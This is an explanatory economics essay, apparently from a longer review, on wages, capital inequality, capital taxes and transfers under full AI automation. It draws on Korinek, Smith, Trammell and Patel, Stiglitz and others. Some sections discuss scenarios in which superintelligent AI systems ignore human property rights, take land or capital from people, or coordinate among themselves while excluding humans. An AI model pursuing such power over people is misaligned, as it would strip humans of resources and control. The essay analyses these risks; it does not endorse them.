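The person's comparative advantage is the same in every row, and trade is still better than making reports and drawings alone, but the earnings don't buy enough food. Someone with enough land could grow food and turn down any wage that bought less than they could grow, but a person without land has nothing to fall back on. In an interview with Pethokoukis (2022), *5 Quick Questions for … Economist Anton Korinek on AI*, Korinek said the theory shows that both sides can gain from exchange but "does not predict that the terms of that exchange will be sufficiently favorable" to live on.

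### Will AI stay expensive?

The economics blogger Noah Smith gives the best reply in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). He accepts all this but argues that the rental price of AI will stay high. A shortage of computing power limits AI but not people, who do not need it to work. In Smith's example, a certain amount of computing power can provide a medical appointment worth $1,000 or engineering work worth $2,000, while a human doctor can provide an appointment worth $200. Using the AI as a doctor would give up $1,000 of value, so it does the engineering and the human sees the patient, even though the AI is five times better at medicine.

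The obvious objection is that an AI can be copied. If another unit of computing power costs $50, the owner can run a second copy to see the patient while the first continues the engineering. The patient then gets an appointment worth $1,000 for about $50. The human doctor's appointment, worth $200, would be a worse deal even if it were free, so the doctor cannot charge for the work at all. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, similarly argues that few people would choose a human surgeon if an AI surgeon had a higher success rate, and that explaining a job to a person may take longer than having an AI do it.

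Smith answers that his argument holds even if AI becomes abundant, because more AI makes society richer, a richer society wants more AI, and the value of its best uses keeps rising. He is right about demand, but if suppliers can keep building computing power at $50 a unit, they will respond to higher demand by building more, and the price will stay near $50. His argument therefore requires computing power to remain hard to produce. His evidence is Rock's law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. But over the same decades the performance of leading chips doubled about every two years, so computing power got cheaper even though factories became more expensive. A shortage could still last for years, and wages could hold up during that time.

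AI and people both need land and energy. Smith concedes that if more energy were all it took to make more computing power, "it could make economic sense to starve human beings". He notes that horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but their numbers still collapsed after cars arrived because the city land and human care they needed had become more valuable for other uses. He expects governments to step in before this happens to people, by taxing the owners of AI or limiting its use of resources. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* observes that this is a political argument rather than an economic one.

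When Smith reposted the piece in 2026, he stressed that he had called good jobs possible, not guaranteed. He now presents it as an argument for laws to stop data centres from taking too much of the land and energy that people need. His position is closer to Barnett's than their titles suggest, and they differ mainly on how long a shortage of chips would protect wages.

### Korinek and Suh's scenarios

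*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models the path to full automation. It divides all work into small tasks and ranks them by the computing power a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task up to a threshold that rises each year, and only people can do the tasks above it. As in Jones's automation model, the tasks are complements.

Automation raises wages at first, because machines make the economy more productive and people concentrate on the tasks that machines cannot do. But as automation spreads, workers crowd into fewer tasks, until labour is no scarcer than capital and a worker earns only as much as a unit of capital. This happens when the automated fraction of tasks reaches K/(K + L), where K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour. With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, the fraction is 10/11, so the fall in wages is complete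 while about 9 percent of tasks still require a person. In one illustration with strongly complementary tasks, wages climb until machines can do slightly more than 80 percent of tasks and then drop by about 85 percent.

Investment delays the fall, because more capital makes labour scarce again. The outcome depends on how fast saving builds up capital relative to how fast tasks are automated. With the parameter values that Korinek and Suh use, capital can grow by 18 percent a year in the long run. If the fraction of tasks left to people shrinks by less than 9 percent a year, wages grow for ever, at twice the rate of automation. Between 9 and 18 percent, wages still grow, but faster automation slows their growth. Above 18 percent, wages collapse and never recover, even if some tasks always stay human.

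Their simulations cover four cases:

| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Human tasks shrink by 1 percent a year and never run out | Rise by about 2 percent a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
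| Bout of automation | Machines quickly take over many tasks, but a long tail stays human | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

Once machines can do everything, wages collapse, though not to zero, however much people save. With the starting values in the simulations, the wage falls by about 64 percent, from about 1.4 to 0.5. Workers in this model would also earn 0.5 without any automation, which fits with Restrepo's wage floor. Someone who earned twenty times subsistence before the collapse would still earn about seven times subsistence after it.

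Wages fall further when production also depends on a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals or energy. Korinek and Suh add a fixed factor that receives 10 percent of output and rerun the business-as-usual case. Wages then peak after about 10 years, and after 25 years labour is no scarcer than capital, even though some tasks always stay human. As capital accumulates against the fixed resource, the return on capital falls until it just covers wear and tear (10 percent a year) and the 4 percent that savers require. Investment then stops adding to the capital stock. A worker earns the same as a unit of capital, 0.14, compared with 0.5 without the fixed factor. The model has no price of food, so it doesn't establish whether 0.14 is enough to live on.

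Two extensions are more favourable to workers. If AI also automates research, technology improves so quickly that wages surge along with output. Korinek and Suh expect scarce resources to limit this growth eventually, but they do not model automated research and scarcity together, so their results do not show how long Barnett's period of rising wages would last. Society could also reserve some jobs for people, such as priest, judge and lawmaker. A government could keep wages growing by slowing automation to the rate that is best for workers, but the economy would eventually forgo almost all of its potential output.

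They also examine Smith's shortage of computing power. When machines suddenly become able to do many new tasks, the computing power to run them is scarce and earns very high returns. Wages fall as firms add computing power, then recover once it has replaced everyone in those tasks and people have moved to other work. In the end, computing power earns the same return as any other capital, because firms can always build more.

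### Models since 2024

Korinek and colleagues have since examined the short-run version of the argument, in which capital cannot keep up with AI. In their "substantial" scenario for 2030, AI raises the average wage by 5.5 percent if investors supply all the capital that firms want at an unchanged price. Under their standard assumption, in which capital becomes more expensive, the gain is 1.9 percent. Wages can fall if the supply of capital responds too little and automation saves little on each task. In the "extreme" scenario, cognitive workers earn 11.5 percent less than they would without AI, and everyone else earns 34 percent more. The model leaves out advances in robotics and ends in 2030, so it does not test Barnett's long-run claim.

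In Edhan and Hellman's analysis, labour income depends on the product of how much work still needs people, how much AI helps them do it, and how productive the rest of the economy is. As the economy approaches full automation, the first factor shrinks toward zero, so labour income holds up only if the other two grow fast enough to compensate.

In *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), people can be better or worse than AI at coordinating a team. A worker with the same abilities as an AI is worth the cost of one machine, while a good coordinator can earn more than an AI that is far better than people at everything else. But in the paper's simulation, as AI improves, ordinary workers lose their jobs, coordinators switch to running teams of AI systems, and both groups' wages fall.

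A more hopeful possibility is that people will pay for things only people can provide. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, machine-made goods can satisfy people only up to a point, so as people get richer they spend nearly all their income on things like live music and sport, and performers earn most of it. Korinek's slides for a Bank of England talk, *Transformative AI* (2026), also list human connection, sport, religion and the oversight of AI as work that might remain. But this kind of work pays well only if the customers are people with money, so its pay depends on both the consumer premise and the ownership premise.

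Economists have not settled whether full automation would raise or lower wages. According to the 2026 journal version of Trammell and Korinek's review, the answer depends on returns to scale, the importance of natural resources and the kind of technology firms develop.

### Low wages and low welfare

Barnett is broadly optimistic about human welfare despite his forecast for wages. He thinks people could live well on investments, government benefits or charity, and that the last two are especially promising if AI systems reliably support human well-being. He also warns that people could lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution, and would then have no adequate wage to fall back on.

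In Korinek and Suh's model, a single household supplies all the labour and owns all the capital, so its welfare can rise even when its wage does not. After wages collapse in the AGI scenarios, the household's wage stays at 0.5, while its consumption eventually grows by 18 percent a year. Even a wage of zero would barely affect its welfare. A real worker who owned no capital would have only the wage of 0.5 to live on and would not share in the growth.

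If rents rise, a family that rents the land where it grows its food could lose that land, while a family that earns the same wage but owns an identical plot can keep feeding itself, provided that nobody takes the plot away.

Low wages imply deaths in a model only if it includes a cost of staying alive that changes with the prices of food, land and energy, and accounts for people who can grow their own food. It must also state its assumptions about ownership, enforcement and transfers for each person, not only for people as a group. Finally, it needs a rule that ties population to income. Korinek and Suh's model has no such rule because it fixes labour at one unit throughout.

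## Trammell and Patel: inequality among people who still own everything

Korinek and Suh's model has only one household. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel ask what happens when some households own far more than others. Trammell is an economist who co-wrote the review of growth models with Korinek, and Patel hosts a podcast that often covers AI. They argue that once machines can do all the work, "approximately everything will eventually belong to those who are wealthiest" at that point, or to their heirs, unless governments around the world tax capital heavily.

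### Why saving by the rich used to raise wages

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next, unless shocks such as wars or spendthrift heirs interrupt it, because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. A worker with two hands gets little from a third hammer, so as the rich accumulate capital, each unit of it earns less and workers become more valuable.

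Suppose capital owners have 100 units of capital earning 10 percent a year, and they save until they have 200. If there are too few workers to use the new equipment, the return might drop to 4 percent. The owners would then earn 8 a year instead of 10, and wages would rise because each worker would have more equipment. But if machines stay useful no matter how many there are, the return might fall only to 9 percent, and the owners would earn 18.

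Most of the evidence suggests that economies so far have resembled the first case. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies that found capital is not a close substitute for labour, at least in the United States. They also point out that if capital could already produce more capital without workers, each improvement in technology would permanently raise the growth rate. The leading economies have instead grown at a fairly steady rate for centuries.

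Full automation would bring about the second case. Trammell and Patel use the term to mean that machines could produce every good and service, or a close substitute, and that capital is abundant. People might still work, even for high wages, but wages would be a vanishing share of total income. Further saving by the rich would no longer raise other people's incomes much.

### How unequal incomes could become

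Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything. The coefficient is the average difference between what two people picked at random have, divided by twice the mean. If half the population has nothing and everyone else has $2, the average difference is $1 and the mean is $1, so the Gini is 0.5.

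| | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| US income before redistribution | 0.42 |
| Highest national figure on record for income (South Africa, 2014) | 0.63 |
| US wealth | 0.75 |
| US ownership of public shares | Above 0.9 |
| Income after full automation, with equal saving rates and returns | About 0.95 |

Income is more equal than wealth today because most income comes from wages. When nearly all income comes from capital, income becomes as unequal as the ownership of capital. The US income Gini would then rise to about 0.75, assuming everyone held the same mix of assets.

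Inequality would probably rise further, because poorer people tend to own assets that would gain less. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in real estate, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to making robots or computers. Company shares should do much better, but the richest 1 percent of Americans own 54 percent of public shares, while the bottom half own 1 percent. Trammell and Patel get a Gini of 0.9 for shares by treating holdings as equal within each of four wealth groups. Evening out holdings within a group can never raise the Gini, so this figure is a lower bound, although they say it isn't strictly one. Their figure of 0.95 is an illustration of where income inequality might settle, not a calculation.

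Inequality would settle there only if everyone saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return. Suppose capital earns 20 percent a year, and one family saves 90 percent of its income while another saves half. The first family's wealth grows by 18 percent a year and the second's by 10 percent. If they start out equal, the first is about 33 times as rich after 50 years and more than 1,000 times as rich after a century. The second family also grows much richer, but its share of their combined wealth keeps shrinking. In the past, the first family's saving would have reduced its own returns and raised the second family's wages.

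The rich may also earn higher returns, because some of the fastest-growing firms are private and closed to small investors. Private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. Trammell has since become more hopeful. In a June 2026 podcast interview with Patel, he guessed that ordinary people would find it easier to invest in the whole economy, partly because AI could help firms meet the requirements for going public.

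Inequality also depends on people's attitudes to risk. Investors who are too cautious fall behind, and those who take too many risks eventually lose nearly everything. If everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, nearly all wealth will almost certainly end up with people who roughly follow the Kelly rule, which means investing to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth.

The same process applies to countries. Poor countries have been catching up by importing equipment that makes their workers more productive, but that stops working once production no longer needs workers. Each country's relative income would then depend mainly on how much capital per person it had to begin with. Some countries would also have income from natural resources, but such income is only about 5 percent of the world total.

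### Does the labour share have to reach zero?

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI may raise capital's share of income but doubts that this share will reach 100 percent. He argues that it could do so only if machines replaced labour perfectly and made it worthless, or if capital grew without limit. But perfect substitution doesn't make labour worthless. The wage stays the same, and labour's share approaches zero only if capital keeps growing, so the first condition depends on the second.

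Albrecht has a good reason to doubt that capital would grow forever. People will keep adding to it only if the return covers its loss of value and rewards them for waiting. AI hardware might lose 30 percent of its value a year, mostly because better hardware replaces it, and savers might want another 3 percent. Capital would therefore have to earn more than 33 percent a year, no matter how much of it already existed. If the return fell below that level, capital would stop growing, and its share of income might settle at 70 or 80 percent.

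But hardware becomes obsolete because newer hardware is better value. A $100 machine that earns $30 a year returns 30 percent, short of the 33 percent. If next year's version costs $50 and does the same work, it returns 60 percent, as long as people will still pay $30 for the work. They might not, and in the podcast interview Trammell gave what he called a pessimistic version of Moore's law: "every 18 months, the value of computation halves". So the dispute is partly about whether people will run out of uses for what machines produce.

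In the Forethought essay, Trammell asked whether people would spend most of their money on live music, sport and other human work. He concluded that they probably would not, and that the labour share would still approach zero. Land and historical artifacts would stay scarce too. Rivals could spend ever more on armies, lawsuits and marketing, because the aim is to have more than the other side. Some people might also have an almost unlimited desire for extra years of life or for creating happy artificial minds. A single person who never tired of accumulating capital could in principle push the capital share to 100 percent.

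Inequality could reach record levels even if Albrecht is right. If capital earned 80 percent of income, its ownership had a Gini of 0.9, and everyone earned the same wage, the income Gini would be 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, higher than South Africa's 0.63.

### The premises

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz listed the essay's premises in his reply, *Dos Capital*, and marked several as implicit. The table follows his list. The premises in the last two rows are needed only for the proposed tax.

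| Premise | Stated in the essay? |
|---|---|
| AI helps to create a stable world in which wealth passes to descendants | Yes |
| Large investors have better opportunities and earn higher returns | Yes |
| Machines can replace all labour | Yes |
| Governments do little to redistribute wealth | Yes |
| Humanity survives and thrives | No |
| People own most of the capital | No |
| People stay in control of their decisions and invest sensibly | No |
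| Others respect private property indefinitely, however much someone owns | No |
| A human government can make owners pay taxes | Only in part |
| That government is democratic | Discussed, with reasons for hope |

Trammell and Patel's unstated premises include the survival, ownership and enforcement premises. They come closest to stating the ownership premise when they write that the entrepreneurs of the future will be "pieces of capital, owned and passed down". They also assume that the best AI advisers will make everyone's investment decisions. This means people don't need to be clever investors, but it requires the advisers to act in their clients' interests.

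Zvi agrees that the conclusion follows from the full list, and calls it "basic math". But not every item is necessary. Differences in saving are enough to widen inequality, even if large investors earn no higher returns than small ones. And people's holdings can become increasingly unequal even if people don't own most of the capital.

### Would AI systems respect human property?

Many of the essay's critics thought it had missed a bigger problem than inequality. Zvi quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher known for warning that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Yudkowsky objected to the "huge, bizarre, and unflagged presumption" that human property rights are like laws of physics. He thought a superintelligent AI would ignore legal titles.

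The technology analyst Ben Thompson makes a milder version of this objection in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*. He finds it odd that AI could become so capable and still be under human control and subject to the property law of 2025. He thinks it is more realistic that people would lose control of it. If AI did produce great abundance under human control, he would expect people's ideas about property to change considerably.

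Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that if AI systems wanted secure property for themselves, they would have a reason not to seize anyone else's. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Yudkowsky co-wrote, replies that they could respect each other's property and still take people's, just as a farmer who takes a hen's eggs doesn't threaten the neighbours' belongings. AI systems might also be able to confirm that they can trust each other by inspecting each other's minds, without extending that trust to people.

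People could also lose their position without theft. In a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, Jan Kulveit predicts that the human share of capital will fall to roughly zero, partly because rapid change will create new kinds of capital and AI systems will be better at spotting which ones to buy. Zvi argues that AI systems will find it hard to do business if they cannot own property. If they can own it, he expects them to end up with all the capital, even if everyone respects human property rights.

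The essay can naturally be defended as making only a conditional claim, that inequality will grow if ownership still means something. The introduction partly supports this reading. Trammell and Patel write that their aim is "just to explore what follows" from accepting Piketty's model in a world where capital drives growth, and that they won't try to cover every implication of AGI. But they don't mention the survival of human property as one of the conditions, and they also make forecasts, writing that Piketty "will probably be right about the future". In a note accompanying a repost of the essay, Patel predicted that the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors would control "all the galaxies". Readers could reasonably take that as a claim about what will happen.

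### When AI systems own some of the capital

Suppose that AI systems start with 1 percent of all capital. Their capital grows by 20 percent a year, while everything people own grows by 15 percent. With continuous compounding, after t years

AI-owned capital / human-owned capital = (1/99) × e^(0.05t)

The two are equal when t = ln(99)/0.05, or about 92 years. If everyone's capital grows at the same rate, their wealth Gini stays at its starting value, here the US figure of 0.75.

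| Year | Owned by AI systems | Owned by people | Human-owned capital, compared with year 0 | Gini among people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 99% | 1 | 0.75 |
| 50 | 11% | 89% | 1,800 times | 0.75 |
| 92 | 50% | 50% | About 1 million times | 0.75 |
| 136 | 90% | 10% | About 720 million times | 0.75 |
| 184 | 99% | 1% | About 970 billion times | 0.75 |

AI systems' share of wealth can grow without theft or better investing. If people and AI systems both earn 20 percent on their capital, but people spend a quarter of that income while AI systems reinvest all of it, human-owned capital grows by 15 percent and AI-owned capital by 20 percent. This is the same process that makes one family 33 times as rich as another. Trammell and Patel predict that the most patient savers will inherit the earth, but their argument doesn't require those savers to be human. If AI systems can own property and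 save more than people do, that argument undermines the essay's assumption that people will still own everything.

Patel raised this possibility himself in the podcast interview, suggesting that even without a catastrophe, competition would favour AI systems or firms that keep growing, and that their preferences could come to determine what the economy produces. He and Trammell discussed a self-replicating space probe that legally owned itself. Trammell thought the labour share in such a world might still be high "the way we usually count it", so official statistics might not show how little of the wealth people had.

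Some people could keep up with the AI systems by saving just as much. Suppose a few families own 1 percentage point of the 99 percent that people hold at the start, and spend almost nothing, so their capital also grows by 20 percent a year. In the long run, those families and the AI systems would each own about half of everything. The human share would never fall below half, but the Gini among people would approach 1 because those families would own nearly all human wealth. Judged by the Gini, people would look much worse off than in the table, although as a group they would keep far more of the total.

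The Gini coefficient among people therefore does not measure how well people are doing compared with AI systems. If AI systems owned 99.9 percent of everything and people divided the rest equally, the Gini would be zero. The Gini can also improve because people die. In the economy where half the population had nothing, it was 0.5, and it would fall to zero if that half starved.

The human share is a better measure of control over the economy, but it has limits too. By year 184, people own only 1 percent of the capital but have almost a trillion times as much as before. If they needed only things that machines can make, they would be extremely rich. But the owners of the other 99 percent could outbid them for land.

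Zvi and Thompson both question whether inequality would matter much given such abundance. Zvi would happily accept a thousand times his current wealth, along with freedom from ageing and death, even if other people owned galaxies. According to Zvi, Patel thinks inequality on that scale would be hard to justify even if everyone had $10 million a year. Zvi takes more seriously the worry that wealth turns into political power. But that worry is also a reason to care about the share of wealth that humans hold, since AI systems with most of the wealth might gain power in the same way.

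The conditional defence works for the inequality result. If people can keep and reinvest their capital, and some persistently save more than others, inequality among them will grow whether or not AI systems own most of the economy. The defence doesn't work for the larger claim that nearly everything will belong to today's richest people or their heirs, because if AI systems own most of the economy, those people could own nearly all human wealth and still have only a small share of the total.

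### The global capital tax

Trammell and Patel mainly propose a steeply progressive global tax on capital. They accept that it would discourage saving, which would slow growth more than it does today because an automated economy grows by accumulating capital. They still consider it essentially the only way to limit inequality in wealth and pre-tax income. In a note added in January 2026, they acknowledge that a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, would be more efficient in a simple model, but wealth would still become completely concentrated.

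The tax has to be global because capital can move. Today, a factory needs workers with the right skills, but robots could run one almost anywhere, perhaps even in international waters or outer space. High returns would also let capital move faster. If an investor splits capital equally between two countries and earns 100 percent a year, reinvesting all the earnings in one of them would double the capital there within a year. At 5 percent, doubling it would take about eight years. A tax haven that attracted enough capital might outgrow the rest of the world and become too powerful to punish.

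Albrecht objects that a capital tax would hurt workers during the transition, even if every country took part, because savers could still avoid it by spending their money instead. Suppose savers require a 5 percent return after tax, and governments impose a 50 percent tax. Capital must then earn 10 percent before tax, so owners let the stock shrink until it does, perhaps from 100 units to 60. The tax raises 3 a year, half of the 6 that the remaining capital earns. But workers now have less equipment, and if the stock falls steadily as the required return rises, total wages drop by about 4 a year, so workers would lose even if they received all the revenue.

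The objection that a capital tax lowers wages by reducing the amount of capital is strong while workers still depend on capital to be productive. It is much weaker under full automation. If machines are perfect substitutes for people, the wage doesn't depend on the amount of capital, so the tax cannot lower it. The tax would still slow growth, which Trammell and Patel already accept.

But somebody has to collect the tax, and Trammell and Patel recognise that people might lose political power once the economy no longer needs their work. They suggest that power could instead rest on the ability to cause destruction, since AI may give many more people access to dangerous tools such as engineered viruses. They hope this would earn ordinary people a say in making laws without bringing society down. Kulveit replies in his comment that biological weapons endanger people far more than a state that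 runs on machines. He adds that if the threat did work, it would give such a state a reason to keep the human population small and under control.

Trammell and Patel don't discuss AI systems as taxpayers, although the effect of the tax depends heavily on whether it covers them. In the example above, suppose that only people pay, and that the tax reduces their saving enough to cut the growth of human-owned capital from 15 to 13 percent a year. AI systems would then own half of everything after about 66 years instead of 92. If a tax instead took 5 percent of AI-owned capital each year, that capital would grow no faster than people's, and the AI systems' share would stay at 1 percent.

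The conditional defence therefore fails for the tax, because governments have to choose policies without knowing which premises will hold. If AI systems can own capital without paying the tax, it could speed up the loss of the human share. If no human government can make the owners of capital pay, the tax will raise nothing. Trammell and Patel say designing a global capital tax that lasts may one day be "the world's most pressing problem", but governments would first have to be able to enforce any tax on the AI systems that run the economy.

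## Korinek and Stiglitz: transfers and the question of who would make them

Trammell and Patel's capital tax is a recent version of an older argument, that AI will make the economy so much richer that the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. The standard statement of this argument is Korinek and Stiglitz's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017, published in a conference volume in 2019). Korinek and Stiglitz warn that it is too easy for economists to say that technology can benefit everybody without saying how.

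### When everyone can gain

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Suppose a machine makes its owner $100 richer and costs a worker $40. If the owner pays the worker $50, both are better off, so the change is a Pareto improvement. If the owner pays nothing, the change isn't a Pareto improvement, although total income rises by $60 in both cases.

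Korinek and Stiglitz begin with an ideal market in which people can insure themselves against AI before they know whether they will be workers or innovators. The winners would then owe the losers a payout. Nobody sells this insurance, partly because it is hard to write a contract about a technology that doesn't exist yet. Since an ideal market would have delivered compensation, they think people who oppose it in the name of free markets misunderstand what an ideal market would do.

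If the government can redistribute income at no cost, a more productive technology can always make everyone better off. But taxes may discourage so much production that no tax policy would fully compensate workers for their losses. Workers would then be right to oppose the technology, as the Luddites opposed textile machines in England.

Workers can lose even as the economy grows because innovation moves income in two ways. First, innovators collect a surplus, often more than their work cost them, because patents and market power keep rivals out. Korinek and Stiglitz think governments could tax much of this surplus without discouraging innovation. They doubt that Bill Gates would have worked less hard if he had expected to lose half of what he made above $10 billion. Second, new technology changes wages and prices, which helps or hurts people who had no part in the invention.

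### A worked example

Their simplest model deals with the change in wages:

Y = F(K, H + M)

In an invented example, output is the square root of K × (H + M), where K is traditional capital, H is human labour and M is machine labour, a perfect substitute for human labour. The economy starts with 100 units of capital and 100 workers, then gains 300 units of machine labour.

| | Before machines | Machines arrive | Capital catches up |
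|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| Output | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Wages paid to people | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| Income from machine labour | 0 | 75 | 150 |
| Income from capital | 50 | 100 | 200 |

In this example, adding the machines doubles output but halves wages. Korinek and Stiglitz prove that each small addition of machine labour lowers the earnings of existing labour by exactly as much as it raises the earnings of capital owners. Here capital owners gain 50, of which 25 comes from people and 25 from the first machines, whose earnings fall as more machines are added.

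The owners of capital did nothing to earn the extra 50. If the government takes 25 from them and gives it to the workers, the workers are back at 50 and the owners still have 75, one and a half times what they started with. Whether output stays at 200 depends on what K is.

If K is land, taxing it doesn't reduce output. A landowner who must hand over a quarter of the rent still does best by letting the land to whoever pays most, and the tax doesn't change the amount of land. The same goes for factories that already exist, because their owners have already paid for them. But the government has to tell old factories from new ones, and investors have to believe that it won't tax the new ones later.

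A tax on new capital is riskier. Suppose a 25 percent tax leads owners to keep only 64 units instead of 100. Wages drop to 20, capital earns 80 and the tax raises 20, so workers end up with 40. Getting them back to 50 would take a 37.5 percent tax, which might shrink the capital stock again. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that a capital tax can compensate workers as long as the supply of capital doesn't respond too strongly. They also suggest shortening patents so the public gets lower prices sooner, though this might slow innovation.

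Workers may not need compensation for ever. In the last column, investors have built more capital and wages have recovered to 50 without any tax, although the labour share has fallen from 50 to 12.5 percent. This recovery cannot happen if K is land, because the economy then stays in the middle column and wages fall further with every new machine. But rents also keep rising, so the tax becomes easier to afford. In the land example used earlier to test Restrepo's wage floor, a 9 percent tax on rent would fully cover workers' losses.

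### Superhuman AI and the return of Malthus

The last part of the paper, on AI that is more intelligent than people, is much less optimistic. Korinek and Stiglitz assume that the social and economic system survives, and mention in a footnote that such an AI might wipe out humanity. They describe two possibilities. In the first, rich people use technology to make themselves so much more intelligent than everyone else that they become in effect a separate species. In the second, AI systems develop separately, with their own aims, and people might be unable to assert ownership over them, just as a two-year-old could not enforce property rights against adults.

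In both cases, ordinary people would be in a race of the kind that Thomas Malthus described in 1798, when he argued that scarce resources limit population. AI systems need energy and materials to run and to make more AI systems, and they get better at this every year. The human body needs about as much food and space as it always has. At first people gain as a group, because AI mostly uses things they have little use for, such as silicon. As AI systems multiply, they bid up the price of land and energy, and human incomes buy less. The human population could then shrink without famine, if enough people decided that they couldn't afford to raise children with the space and education they wanted for them. (Korinek has a separate formal model of this race.)

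The land tax could still support everyone in principle, since rents would be enormous. But AI systems would own more and more of the land, and the paper's earlier result assumes a government that can tax the owners.

Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that stopping AI would work, because progress might have to stop well before human level, and a student in a garage might continue it anyway. Their main remedy is to forbid people to sell land and other scarce resources to AI systems, and to give people permanent rights to a share of the energy supply, which would create a kind of human "reservation". Without a ban, many people would sell. If a plot earns its human owner 10 a year and an AI system could earn 50 from it, the AI system can offer far more than the plot is worth to any person. A family that sells and spends the money leaves nothing to its children, who then have to rent at the higher price.

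The alternative is to pay people an income and raise it regularly to keep pace with the price of scarce resources. This works only if the transfer premise holds for as long as people exist. The ban on sales relies instead on the ownership and enforcement premises. Korinek and Stiglitz admit in another footnote that their remedies assume AI systems won't use their powers to override people's property rights.

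### Why governments look after people

Korinek and Stiglitz set aside the politics of compensation, which they say may be the harder question. They do remark that innovators would be wise to share their gains in a democracy where workers are the majority, although each innovator would prefer the others to pay. They also say that workers eventually gained from the Industrial Revolution because governments paid for their education, which innovators supported because they needed skilled workers. Once machines are smart enough, innovators may no longer need skilled workers and may use their wealth to resist redistribution.

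Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine turn the second remark into a general argument in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays. They think governments and large companies care about ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten the power of those in charge. A state funded by taxes on its citizens' work gains by building schools, courts and roads. It also needs people to serve in its army. If AI does the work and the fighting, the state can fund itself by taxing AI companies, and it gains nothing by spending on people. A state that pays for a universal income might also fall behind rivals that spend the money on more AI.

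Drago and Laine's main evidence is the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth and more poverty. Governments of such countries can get revenue from these resources without a productive population. Drago and Laine also point to the history of weapons, where bronze was so scarce that only a small elite could fight with it, and that elite dominated. Iron was plentiful enough to arm much of the population, and power and wealth became more equal. An army of drones might reverse this change.

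Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, reaches similar conclusions but calls the outcome a tail risk, meaning it is unlikely but would be very bad. He notes that European elites in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries shared wealth and power partly to prevent riots and strikes. Strikes don't harm owners who don't need workers, and AI surveillance makes riots easier to stop. He cites research showing that local governments in China bought facial-recognition systems after unrest, and that these systems reduced it.

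Carvalho also expects taxes to become harder to collect. A family that owns a car factory now pays tax on its profits, its workers' wages and its shopping. If it converts the factory to make robots, and the robots grow its food and clean its house, it buys and sells nothing that a government can tax. This is a good objection to taxes on income and sales. It is weaker against a land tax, which the family would owe even if it sold nothing, though someone would still have to enforce the tax.

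### Replies to the political objection

One reply is that people can vote for transfers even if nobody needs their labour. Tilo (2026), in *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses*, reported in July that most Americans think AI companies should hand over half their stock. Drago and Laine themselves cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with relatively strong democracies escaped the damage. So voting probably helps a good deal. But the people in the American survey still have jobs and can still strike, so their answers are better evidence that voters could win a transfer now than that they could keep one for a century.

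Some governments already share income that their citizens did little to produce. Alaska pays every resident a yearly sum from its oil fund, which was $1,312 in 2023 (Fortune, 2024). Norway's fund holds $2.1 trillion and, according to The Fulcrum, now contributes more to the national budget than oil profits do. But Norway had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil.

Two autocracies, Oman and Equatorial Guinea, each earned slightly more than $8,000 a year per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Eibl and Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, attribute such differences to how much rulers fear being overthrown. If they are right, generosity in autocracies depends on a threat that AI might remove.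 None of these governments could do without human workers and soldiers altogether, so even the cases with good outcomes don't fully test the argument.

Altruism might be enough to motivate transfers without any threat. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, point out that essentially every developed country supports large numbers of people whose labour has little market value, including the elderly, the disabled and the destitute. This is a serious problem for the claim that states only invest in people who bring a return, but it doesn't refute it, because retired people vote and workers who pay for others' pensions expect to collect their own. After full automation, the people paying might never expect to need help themselves.

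The other hopeful reply is that the help would cost very little relative to output. If an economy produces $80,000 per person a year and pays everyone $20,000, the payments take 25 percent of output. If output then grows a hundredfold and people still need the same $20,000, the payments take 0.25 percent.

But the price of land may rise with output, as it does in the square-root example when K is land. Suppose a quarter of the $20,000 goes to things that depend on land, such as food and housing, and their prices rise as fast as output.

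| Output compared with today | Cost if prices stay the same | Cost if land-based prices rise with output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 10 times | 2.5% | 8.1% |
| 100 times | 0.25% | 6.4% |
| 1,000 times | 0.025% | 6.3% |

In the last column, the payments always cost at least 6.25 percent of output. That is still affordable, and less than many countries now spend on pensions and health care, but it matters for Drago and Laine's point about rival states. Suppose two countries reinvest half of their output and grow by 20 percent a year, and one of them funds the payments entirely by cutting investment. After 50 years, its economy is about 4 percent smaller than its rival's if the payments cost 0.25 percent of output, and about a third of the size if they cost 6.4 percent.

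If transfers cost little, even weak altruism is enough to motivate them, so this reply greatly strengthens the previous one. It does not help if those in charge have no altruism at all. Equatorial Guinea's government, for example, could have afforded clinics but did not provide them.

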